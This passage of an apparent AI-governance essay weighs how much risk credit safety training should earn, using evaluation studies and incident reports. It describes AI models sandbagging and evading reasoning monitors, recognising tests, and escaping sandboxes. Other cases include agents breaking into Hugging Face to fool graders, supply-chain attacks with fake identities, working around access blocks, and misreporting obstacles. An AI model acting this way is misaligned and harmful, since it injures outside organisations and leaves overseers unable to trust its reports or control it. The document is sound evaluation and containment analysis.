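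For other closed models, the result should count in proportion to the chance that someone steals the weights. Suppose that chance is 5%, and that a theft would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe if the safety training gave no protection. Theft then contributes 0.5 percentage points to inherent risk, as in the earlier example. If the model fails the test, all 0.5 points remain, though the developer could still halve them by making theft half as likely. A good result therefore matters much more for a company with weak security than for one with strong security.

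Testers can also use fine-tuning to bring out abilities that a model may be hiding. This matters for closed models even when theft is very unlikely.

### If no model can pass

One objection is that no current model would pass, so testing would take time and still give every developer zero credit. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" (*Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). If regulators required a pass before release, they would effectively ban capable open models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued against a ban in a July 2026 letter, partly because defenders need capable models too.

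A model whose safety training earns zero credit can still be released if it is safe enough without that credit, as gpt-oss shows. Credit can also be partial. Casper and colleagues accept that enough training on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that the practical aim is to make this sufficiently burdensome. A reviewer can therefore scale the credit to the cost of the cheapest attack that works. Suppose 40% of the risk comes from people who would spend no more than $100, another 40% from people who would spend up to $10,000, and the rest from people with larger budgets. The credit is then zero if the cheapest attack costs $20, 0.4 if it costs $1,000, and 0.8 if it costs $50,000.

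This works best for fine-tuning services, where each attacker has to get past the company's checks and may lose the account. It works less well for theft, since anyone able to steal a well-guarded model can probably afford $1,000 of computing power. With open weights, one person can pay for the attack and give the altered model to everyone else. The thousands of models online with their safety training removed suggest that someone usually will. The credit should therefore depend on the budget of the most determined person likely to publish a copy, which for a popular model could be far more than most users would spend.

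Refusal training has little chance of earning credit for resisting removal, because a free tool can remove it in minutes. Filtering the training data has a better chance, because an attacker needs scarce data as well as computing power to undo it. To earn that credit, a developer would have to show how much data and computing power it takes to rebuild the missing ability for an attacker who also has search tools and documents.

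## Experiments on whether tests draw out a model's full abilities

A model may score badly on a test of weapons biology because it lacks the knowledge, because the testers didn't draw the knowledge out, or because it deliberately underperformed. The difference matters to a reviewer because an attacker may be better than the testers at getting results from the model, and a model that underperforms on a test may not do so elsewhere.

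OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-6 Astra show how far a test score can fall below a model's full abilities. On 60 questions about practical laboratory know-how, Astra scored 63%, well below the expert baseline of 80%. But it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%. The true figure is presumably in between, and OpenAI uses the higher one as a cautious upper bound. OpenAI could make this correction because refusals are visible, whereas a wrong answer looks the same whether the model was ignorant or sandbagging.

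Scores can also be too high. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran its cybersecurity tests on five leading models, with 475 runs per model, and that all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online. Testers therefore need to check how a model got its good results as well as bad ones.

### How testers bring out an ability

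Capability elicitation is the work testers do to draw out a model's full abilities. A thorough attempt has four parts, each requiring more resources than the last.

1. **Better prompts and tools.** Testers give the model worked examples, a web browser, or software that lets it run code and check its work. OpenAI did some of this with Astra and still calls the scores a lower bound, because more prompting, longer runs, different software or fine-tuning could bring out more.
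2. **Many attempts.** If a model solves a task 5% of the time, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent tries. This helps an attacker only if they can tell which answer is right, so it matters more for hacking, where an exploit either works or doesn't, than for a month-long laboratory procedure.
3. **A version trained not to refuse.** OpenAI made one of these from gpt-oss before releasing it. This removes open refusals, but the model may still underperform without saying so.
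4. **Fine-tuning on the task.** Testers train the model on correct solutions to the kind of problem in the test. With enough solutions they may teach the model something it didn't know. That is a fair test if a thief could do the same training, but it overstates the danger from people who can only type prompts.

### Models built to hold back

To find out whether these methods work, testers need to try them on a model whose real ability is known. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues created password-locked models for this purpose, training them to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to measure what a model can really do, then see how much of that ability testers recover without it.

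In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a contest that AISI organised. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two of them were, Cedar and Oak. Cedar did badly on a wide range of tests by imitating the answers of a much smaller model, while Oak did badly only on hacking challenges.

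The other three models were honest, but the red team tried to make them look dishonest. It trained Baobab to overuse double negatives and Maple to switch languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked larger.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts, and used probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging.

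| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team caught Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but wrongly accused all three honest models. It wrote that "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the other sandbagger. With training, it caught Cedar and correctly cleared Maple, but it missed Oak and wrongly accused the other two honest models. It therefore got two of five right, while tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. The confidence percentages it reported may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% confidence in every sandbagger to win. In an easier trial game, for which the red team made only a token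 effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest models.

Prompting caused many of the mistakes. The blue team expected sandbaggers to improve more than honest models when it changed the prompt, but honest models often improved as much or more, even with prompts unrelated to the task. The probes picked out Cedar, but they also responded to double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. The blue team even found Yew suspicious because it assumed that a model of Yew's apparent size should do better, although the team had the same small model, without the padding, as a trusted comparison.

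For a safety review, the fine-tuning results matter more than the score of two out of five, because a reviewer who has to set safeguards needs to know what a model can do but doesn't need to know whether it was hiding anything. Fine-tuning Cedar on a single correct solution from each test brought out all of its hidden ability. The blue team ran out of time before trying this with Oak on the hacking challenges, but it worked when the researchers tried it after the game.

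Training sometimes raised scores above the models' original abilities. Oak's hacking score rose by 35 percentage points after training, while the password raised it by only 13. Baobab, which had no hidden abilities, gained 10 points on a test of difficult science questions. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always made the same moves and the models could copy a winning game. Overestimating a model's abilities leads a developer to take some unnecessary precautions, which is usually better than missing a dangerous ability.

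The solution has to come from the right kind of test, since training on other tasks did not help against a model like Oak that sandbags on only one. Training against refusals did not work on either sandbagging model, and Taylor and colleagues warn that it could even teach a model to underperform quietly instead of refusing. The blue team took its solutions from a stronger model, which the developer of the world's most capable model could not do. That developer would need experts to write the solutions, and for some dangerous tasks there may be no expert who can or should write them.

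Two successes are also weak evidence. A method that has worked on two sandbagging models out of two could still fail on as many as 78% of them, at 95% confidence, by the calculation behind the rule of three. It would have to work on 59 in a row to bring that figure below 5%. Taylor and colleagues also point out that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that started sandbagging on its own.

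### GPT-6 Astra, told to underperform

In 2026 OpenAI ran a related experiment on a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, instructing it to do badly on tests and, in one version, to avoid being caught. The experiment therefore measured Astra's ability to sandbag when told to, and is not evidence that it sandbags unprompted.

One test had 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did worse when told to, with accuracy falling from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI had another AI model look for signs of deliberate failure in the reasoning each model wrote before answering. When the instructions included avoiding detection, this monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On a set of 50 programming tasks, it didn't catch Astra on any. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag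 covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

Part of this problem existed before Astra. OpenAI also tested the first layer of its everyday monitoring system, which has access to a model's answers and actions as well as its reasoning. On the multiple-choice questions, it caught almost no sandbagging by either model, even when nobody had told them to hide it. The specialised monitor caught Sol's sandbagging because Sol's written reasoning revealed it.

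Reassuringly, telling Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, without telling it to evade the monitor, made no noticeable difference on the multiple-choice questions. Also, when OpenAI gave Astra secret maths problems that needed a lot of written working, a monitor that could see everything always noticed. Covert sandbagging may therefore be limited to tasks that Astra can do with little written reasoning.

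That limit is moving quickly. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), AISI found that Astra could solve, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they had expected.

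OpenAI concluded that Astra had not reached the "Critical" level in biology or the "High" level in AI self-improvement. The sandbagging result matters here because hidden ability could make either conclusion wrong. A reviewer should ask whether Astra's scores in these two areas hold up after fine-tuning on the tasks. The result doesn't cast doubt on Astra's cybersecurity rating, which was already at the top of OpenAI's scale.

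### When a model recognises the test

Tests of conduct, which check whether a model follows rules or stays within its permissions, have the same weakness as tests of ability. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave as it thinks the testers want, so the result may not apply outside the test.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The figure doesn't show that the model was sure it was being evaluated, or that considering the possibility changed what it did.

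Anthropic came closer to measuring that in its own behavioural audit, where it examined the model's internal activity and counted the transcripts in which recognising a test appeared to shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives the share as 43% for Mythos 5.2 and 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. According to the post, Anthropic's published results give almost no idea whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

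This makes an apparently large improvement hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files and connections a program can use. According to Help Net Security's report on the November launch, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. In Siren, another Anthropic test of this type described in Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Mythos 5 misused outside resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models in between 0.6% and 1.6%.

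The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a reduction of 92% overall, but it may not hold in the scenarios most like real use. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of Anthropic's scenarios, as it did in AISI's, the other 4% would be the most like real use. Its violation rate in those could be anything from zero to 78%, because 78% of 4% is 3.1%. The 96% comes from a different test and may be too high for this one, so the calculation shows only how wide the uncertainty could be.

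The low rate is probably not due to a lack of ability. 凤凰网 reports that when AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 made in the weakest sandbox succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs. Its good record in Anthropic's sandbox therefore depends mainly on how it chooses to behave, which awareness of a test could change.

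During an AISI hacking test with live internet access, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better in follow-up work, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this was due to better training or awareness of being evaluated.

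Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better. A study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings and access restrictions in a test and in similar cases from real use. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They mentioned being tested in 57 to 84% of test cases and in 5 to 24% of real ones.

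The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They respected warnings 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about this, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, according to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its rates didn't match those in real use.

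A model can also break rules because it believes its environment is simulated. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, but it often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that the setting is simulated, the results are weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world. However, models from other developers had already caused real incidents after wrongly concluding that parts of their environment were simulated.

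### The case that sandbagging is still hypothetical

Sceptics can point out that all the clear examples so far are artificial. Researchers trained Cedar and Oak to underperform, and OpenAI instructed Astra to do so. AISI looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research by Astra and found none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, likewise reports no confirmed sabotage by four earlier models, although two of them often refused to help with the research. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

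These findings are good evidence that sandbagging is not common or crude, but weaker evidence that it never happens. AISI's searches used simulated settings that a model might recognise, and OpenAI has said it would probably miss a careful attempt at sandbagging. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

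The closest thing to an unprompted case comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo gave models a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. This was sabotage of someone else's research rather than underperformance on a test of the model's own abilities, but it shows that a model can quietly do bad work without being told to. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rate as much evidence either way, because Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting.

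Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety-related tasks it doesn't like, according to the news site Transformer. The article gives no measurements to support his suspicion.

The sceptics may well be right about deliberate sandbagging, but that would address only one of the three explanations for a low score. Testers can also miss an ability because they ran out of time, used poor prompts or had no way around refusals. The blue team failed to uncover Oak's secret, partly because it ran out of hours. So a reviewer has reason to ask for strong elicitation even if no model ever sandbags on purpose.

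### What a sound test needs, and what credit is possible without one

A capability test that can cope with these problems would need several things:

- a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with good tools and as many attempts as a real attacker could make
- fine-tuning on correct solutions from the same kind of task, written by experts if no stronger model exists
- locked copies of the model under review, mixed in with unlocked ones, so that the testers' rates of missed abilities and false alarms can be measured
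- a check of the transcripts for cheating
- a report of the time and computing power used

The locked copies serve as positive controls, which published results usually lack. They have to be copies of the model under review, because a method that works on a smaller model may not work on a larger one. Even then, they can't show how well the test would work on a model that resists elicitation in a way nobody has thought to build into a locked copy.

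Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if it does and 0.1% if it doesn't, so the estimate before testing is 1.05%. The model then gets a low score, as any model without the ability would. The upper bound from the two locked models is that the test could miss the ability in 78% of the models that have it. At that rate, the low score reduces the estimate only to 0.93%. If experiments with locked copies have shown that the test misses no more than 5%, the estimate falls to 0.19%.

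Without such a test, a low score should earn almost no credit, and the reviewer should plan as if the model has the ability. Even with such a test, the lower estimate counts as credit for safety training only if the training removed the ability.

For tests of conduct, the testers also have to measure how much a model's awareness of being tested changes the result. They can run the same tasks at different levels of realism, or compare test cases with real ones as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI did something similar by replaying about 54,000 past coding tasks with Astra and with Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious violations than Sol overall, and about 57% fewer in the cases where neither model mentioned being tested. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

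From the sandbox figures alone, a reviewer can reasonably conclude that Mythos 5.2 is probably better behaved than Mythos 5, but not that 92% of the risk is gone. The credit for the newer model's training should be well below the 0.92 those figures would give until there is evidence from cases in which the model had no reason to suspect a test.

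## How tested models behave outside the tests

Tests before release partly serve to predict how a model will behave, and later events can show whether the predictions were right. GPT-6 Astra has one of the fullest records so far. OpenAI reported that Astra broke rules less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found it more likely to attack outsiders without permission.

### OpenAI's tests of Astra's conduct

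OpenAI replayed coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, had both models write a new ending, and used another model to simulate the tools they called. A monitor then graded the endings. A serious flag meant conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, and Sol received 73. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 70%, so Astra almost certainly did better, though the reduction may be less than half. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. At Astra's rate, 100,000 such tasks a day would produce about 63 serious flags.

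OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack a service they had no permission to attack. It used the hardest exercises from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which a model has to break into a target and retrieve a secret string, and planted a second secret in a nearby service that was off limits. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that service in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face incident, described below. It says it did not build training exercises around tests of this kind, although Astra's training did penalise cheating on other tasks.

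Astra was less reliable at other boundaries. When its environment denied access or displayed a content restriction, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

### AISI's simulated attacks

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, placed Astra, Sol and GPT-5.5 partway through simulated hacking exercises. Notes from the model's earlier work showed that everything it had tried had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The instructions listed the networks the model could attack, and the public internet was not among them. An AI model wrote 100 scenarios, and the team ran each one five times, with another model simulating the network and the people on it.

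In the worst runs, Astra found that the target used a piece of open-source software, wrote malicious code for it, created a fake identity and submitted the code to the software's maintainer. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. Astra tried to deliver the code in 29% of runs and Sol in 6%. GPT-5.5, which faced fewer scenarios, never did. The rates would probably have been higher with more time, because some runs ended with the model stuck on an earlier step, such as creating the fake account.

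In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to misbehave in early testing, it tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, reduced this to 4 of 49 runs.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs and always got an automatic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that it was automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A person answering Astra's requests might have stopped some of the attacks, so the 29% applies mainly to agents that work unattended.

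### Whether the two accounts conflict

| | OpenAI's replay | OpenAI's trap | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Ordinary internal coding | The hardest hacking exercises | Hacking exercises after repeated failure |
| Opportunity to break rules | Whatever came up in the task | A planted internal service | Open internet and other people's software |
| Sol | 0.135% | 55.4% | 6% |
| Astra | 0.063% | 0% | 29% |

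The results of the replay and AISI's simulation are consistent, because situations like the ones AISI simulated rarely come up in ordinary coding. If one internal task in 10,000 put Astra in such a situation, the replay would have contained about five of these tasks, and at AISI's rate they would have added one or two serious flags. The replay is good evidence about everyday coding, but it could easily have missed this behaviour.

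The trap result is harder to reconcile with AISI's. Both tests combined a very difficult hacking task with a forbidden shortcut, and both ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, yet Astra did better than Sol in the trap test and worse in AISI's. Training may have taught Astra to leave nearby infrastructure alone, but not to leave strangers on the internet alone. Astra may also have recognised the planted service as a trap, or attacked in AISI's test because it thought the targets were fake.

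Souly and colleagues accept that the last explanation may account for part of the increase over Sol. But Astra often attacked while unsure whether a target was real, and sometimes after describing it as probably real. It once dismissed a 64-character string as fake because it had counted 63. OpenAI's system card reports this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs of an earlier, less realistic version of the test. The two versions may not be comparable, but the behaviour persisted when the simulation became more realistic.

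The results measure different things, but AISI's undercut the general claim OpenAI based on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, described Astra as stronger than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Six days later, on September 9, OpenAI amended the system card to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It told readers to weigh such results against the remaining failures, signs that the model recognised tests, and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI now describes Astra's result of zero in the trap test as limited evidence about other tasks.

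Reviewers can apply that correction by naming the setting whenever they grant credit. Astra's results could support some credit for ordinary coding but none for unattended hacking exercises with internet access. Even for coding, the credit would not be 53%, because Sol had also been through safety training.

### How well earlier results held up

Capability ratings made before release have predicted later test results fairly well. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, whereas OpenAI gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which AISI asked models to take over a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted weakness. Sol failed every time, while Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a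 median cost of $429.

At launch, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. That result looks too reassuring beside AISI's, but the two tests were not equivalent. AISI's network had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

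There is much less evidence on conduct. In OpenAI's tests before release, GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, and the two models ranked in the same order in AISI's later simulation. In AISI's July tests on the live internet, Sol took unsanctioned actions in one of 35 runs, or about 3%, compared with 6% for attempted attacks in the simulation. One case in 35 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1% to about 15%, so this comparison can't show whether the simulation's rate is too high.

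### Incidents during training and testing

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The trouble had started two months earlier, in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on May 8 got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to get online by attacking Artifactory, the internal service that supplied agents with software packages. By the end of May, agents were using Artifactory to leave each other notes, and some had reached the internet.

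In late June, agents in a hacking test took control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI closed the known holes after an outage on July 4 and resumed hacking tests on July 7. Agents found another way out the next day. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

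*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they hoped to learn enough about the automatic grader to fool it. They recognised that the attack was out of scope.

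Most of this was the work of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review required only before a release would not have covered it. Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards. On July 19, agents running another unreleased model used leftover key material to regain administrator access to Artifactory. That model came from the same family as Astra, but the later stages of its training were different.

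The AISI hacking test in which Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations took place in the same month. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately left internet access on. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

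According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had left a test environment connected to the internet. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

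An agent can get around access restrictions even when its task does not involve hacking. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes an agent that was researching public spending on medicine on June 18. An Australian government statistics portal blocked its access to some information, and the agent found a way around the block. Australia's prime minister said OpenAI did not notify the government until September 10.

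### Containment for a model with no credit

The risk starts before the model is finished, and it can be highest during the tests, when testers switch off safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. Until the model passes, its containment has to be strong enough to hold a model that will try to get out. AISI also concluded from its incident that good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

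Suppose a developer plans 10,000 runs of difficult hacking exercises and wants no more than a 10% chance of an escape. If it trusts safety training to limit escape attempts to one run in 1,000, it expects ten attempts, and its containment can have about a 1% chance of failing against each. If it gives the training no credit and assumes that the model attacks in 55% of runs, as Sol did in the trap test, it expects 5,500 attempts, and the chance of failure against each can be only about one in 55,000. These limits assume that the attempts are independent, but at OpenAI hundreds of agents used holes that a few had found.

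The July incidents suggest that, for such containment, agents should not share credentials or any service through which they can leave messages. Testers should also check that every task has a permitted solution. They must monitor the test while it runs, and an unexplained alert should stop it, which did not happen at OpenAI on June 27.

OpenAI tightened its controls after the break-in and again when it learned more about Astra's abilities. On August 7, 2026, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's highest cybersecurity level. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored all the model's tool use and paused any work that did not meet the new rules. It also required conduct tests before employees could use Astra. OpenAI now says that models with Astra's cybersecurity abilities need safeguards against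 unauthorised actions during development as well as before deployment. Under a conditional review, those controls would have been in place before training began.

The main objection to tight containment is that it makes tests less realistic. AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a model cut off from online tools may look less capable than it is. A simulated internet avoids that problem but gives the model evidence that its actions have no real effects. AISI is now building finer controls that let some connections through. If a test still has to leave out tools that an attacker would have, the reviewer should compensate by raising the estimate of the model's ability.

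### When credit should lapse

Credit should lapse when the model or its circumstances have changed so much that the test results no longer apply. Further training is the clearest example, as GPT-6.2's loss of jailbreak resistance shows.

New tools can affect a model's behavior as much as new weights. An agent that behaves well in a closed environment may not behave well once it has a browser, stored passwords or a way to contact other agents. On September 29 OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card on "dots", always-on agents powered by the same model. Results from a replay that tested only the final turn of each task should not be assumed to hold for agents that run continuously. A change to the standing instructions should also prompt a new test, because one sentence had a large effect in AISI's simulation.

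As discussed earlier, new attacks should suspend credit for resistance to jailbreaks or fine-tuning. Similarly, a new way of breaking the rules should suspend credit for good conduct. AISI built its simulation from the July incidents, and Astra's clean record in OpenAI's trap test would not have predicted the simulation's result.

A plan should set in advance the threshold at which evidence from use would end the credit. OpenAI's replay gives a rate of 63 serious flags per 100,000 tasks, with a 95% interval of about 43 to 88. A plan could say that credit for coding lapses if the same monitor raises more than 120 serious flags per 100,000 tasks in real work of the same kind. A low count should not automatically raise the credit, because the monitor may miss some cases, and OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than Sol. For severe conduct, such as breaking into another organisation's systems,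 one confirmed case should be enough to end the credit.

Credit should also expire on a fixed date, even if nobody reports a change. AISI's decision to allow internet access was reasonable at the time but became unsafe as the models improved. With a fixed expiry date, someone would have had to review it.

Credit needs to lapse only in the settings that the new evidence affects. AISI's findings are a good reason to withdraw credit from Astra as an unattended agent with internet access, but they have little bearing on whether it refuses to help someone make a weapon.

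## What happens when a model fails

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra, because the new model had done worse in some safety tests. Seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a developer withholding a finished model after testing its behavior, though OpenAI has left much of the decision unexplained.

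### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI had planned an October launch but announced the cancellation the day before its annual developer conference. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described two regressions in a Wall Street Journal interview carried by Mint. The model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

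In other respects GPT-6.1 Astra was an improvement. It wrote better, finished more difficult tasks without help, and gave up less easily. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and getting it to persist at difficult tasks. A reviewer should therefore set a threshold for each, because a model that stopped at the first obstacle would rarely exceed its authority.

Little is public about the threshold OpenAI used. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, but the company's statement included neither the model's scores nor the score it needed. OpenAI does name some of its tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its October safety report on two smaller models, has sections on obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and "blocker deception", which presumably means false claims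 about what stopped a task.

OpenAI made the decision itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said outsiders need a way to find out how the company reached it.

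Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use the failed model's base model for later versions of GPT-6, although Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports only that the company hopes to. Jain said OpenAI would look for the root cause and reward correct behaviour in further training. There is no public sign that the company deleted the failed model's weights.

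The day after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*, OpenAI reports that the smaller model broke explicit restrictions less often than GPT-6 Sol and was more open about broken search tools. A single verdict on the whole 6.1 generation would have been wrong about one of the two models.

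GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17. The table compares both models with GPT-6 Astra, using Jain's account of the first and the GPT-6.2 system card highlights that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Worse at staying within scope | Similar on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work |
| Honest reporting | Worse: misreported its own actions | Worse: more likely to omit known obstacles |
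| Signs of recognising tests | No public result | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | No public result | Better in some tests |
| Outcome | Withheld | Released |

GPT-6.2 Astra was therefore worse than GPT-6 Astra in one of the two areas that had stopped GPT-6.1. The regression may have been much smaller than GPT-6.1's, and failing to mention an obstacle is arguably less serious than giving a false account of one's actions. But without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had mostly fixed the fault or had accepted a milder form of it.

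GPT-6 Astra is also a poor standard for honest reporting, because a model could match it and still give unreliable accounts of its work. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI researchers who noticed it abandoning working solutions on safety tasks and blaming obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as improving capabilities or as safety research. It met about 16% of the hidden requirements under the first description and about 10% under the second. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged most of the original sessions as misconduct. Marcus Williams said there was no evidence that Astra was acting strategically, and he thinks it may find the tasks suspicious and not want to refuse openly.

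### Earlier failures with other outcomes

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found so much strategic deception that it advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice, said it had fixed a fault in the early version, and released a later one. A conditional review should work this way, with an outside tester finding a problem in time for the developer to correct it. But Apollo's advice applied only to the early version, so a reviewer would restore credit only after the testers had repeated their tests on the released version.

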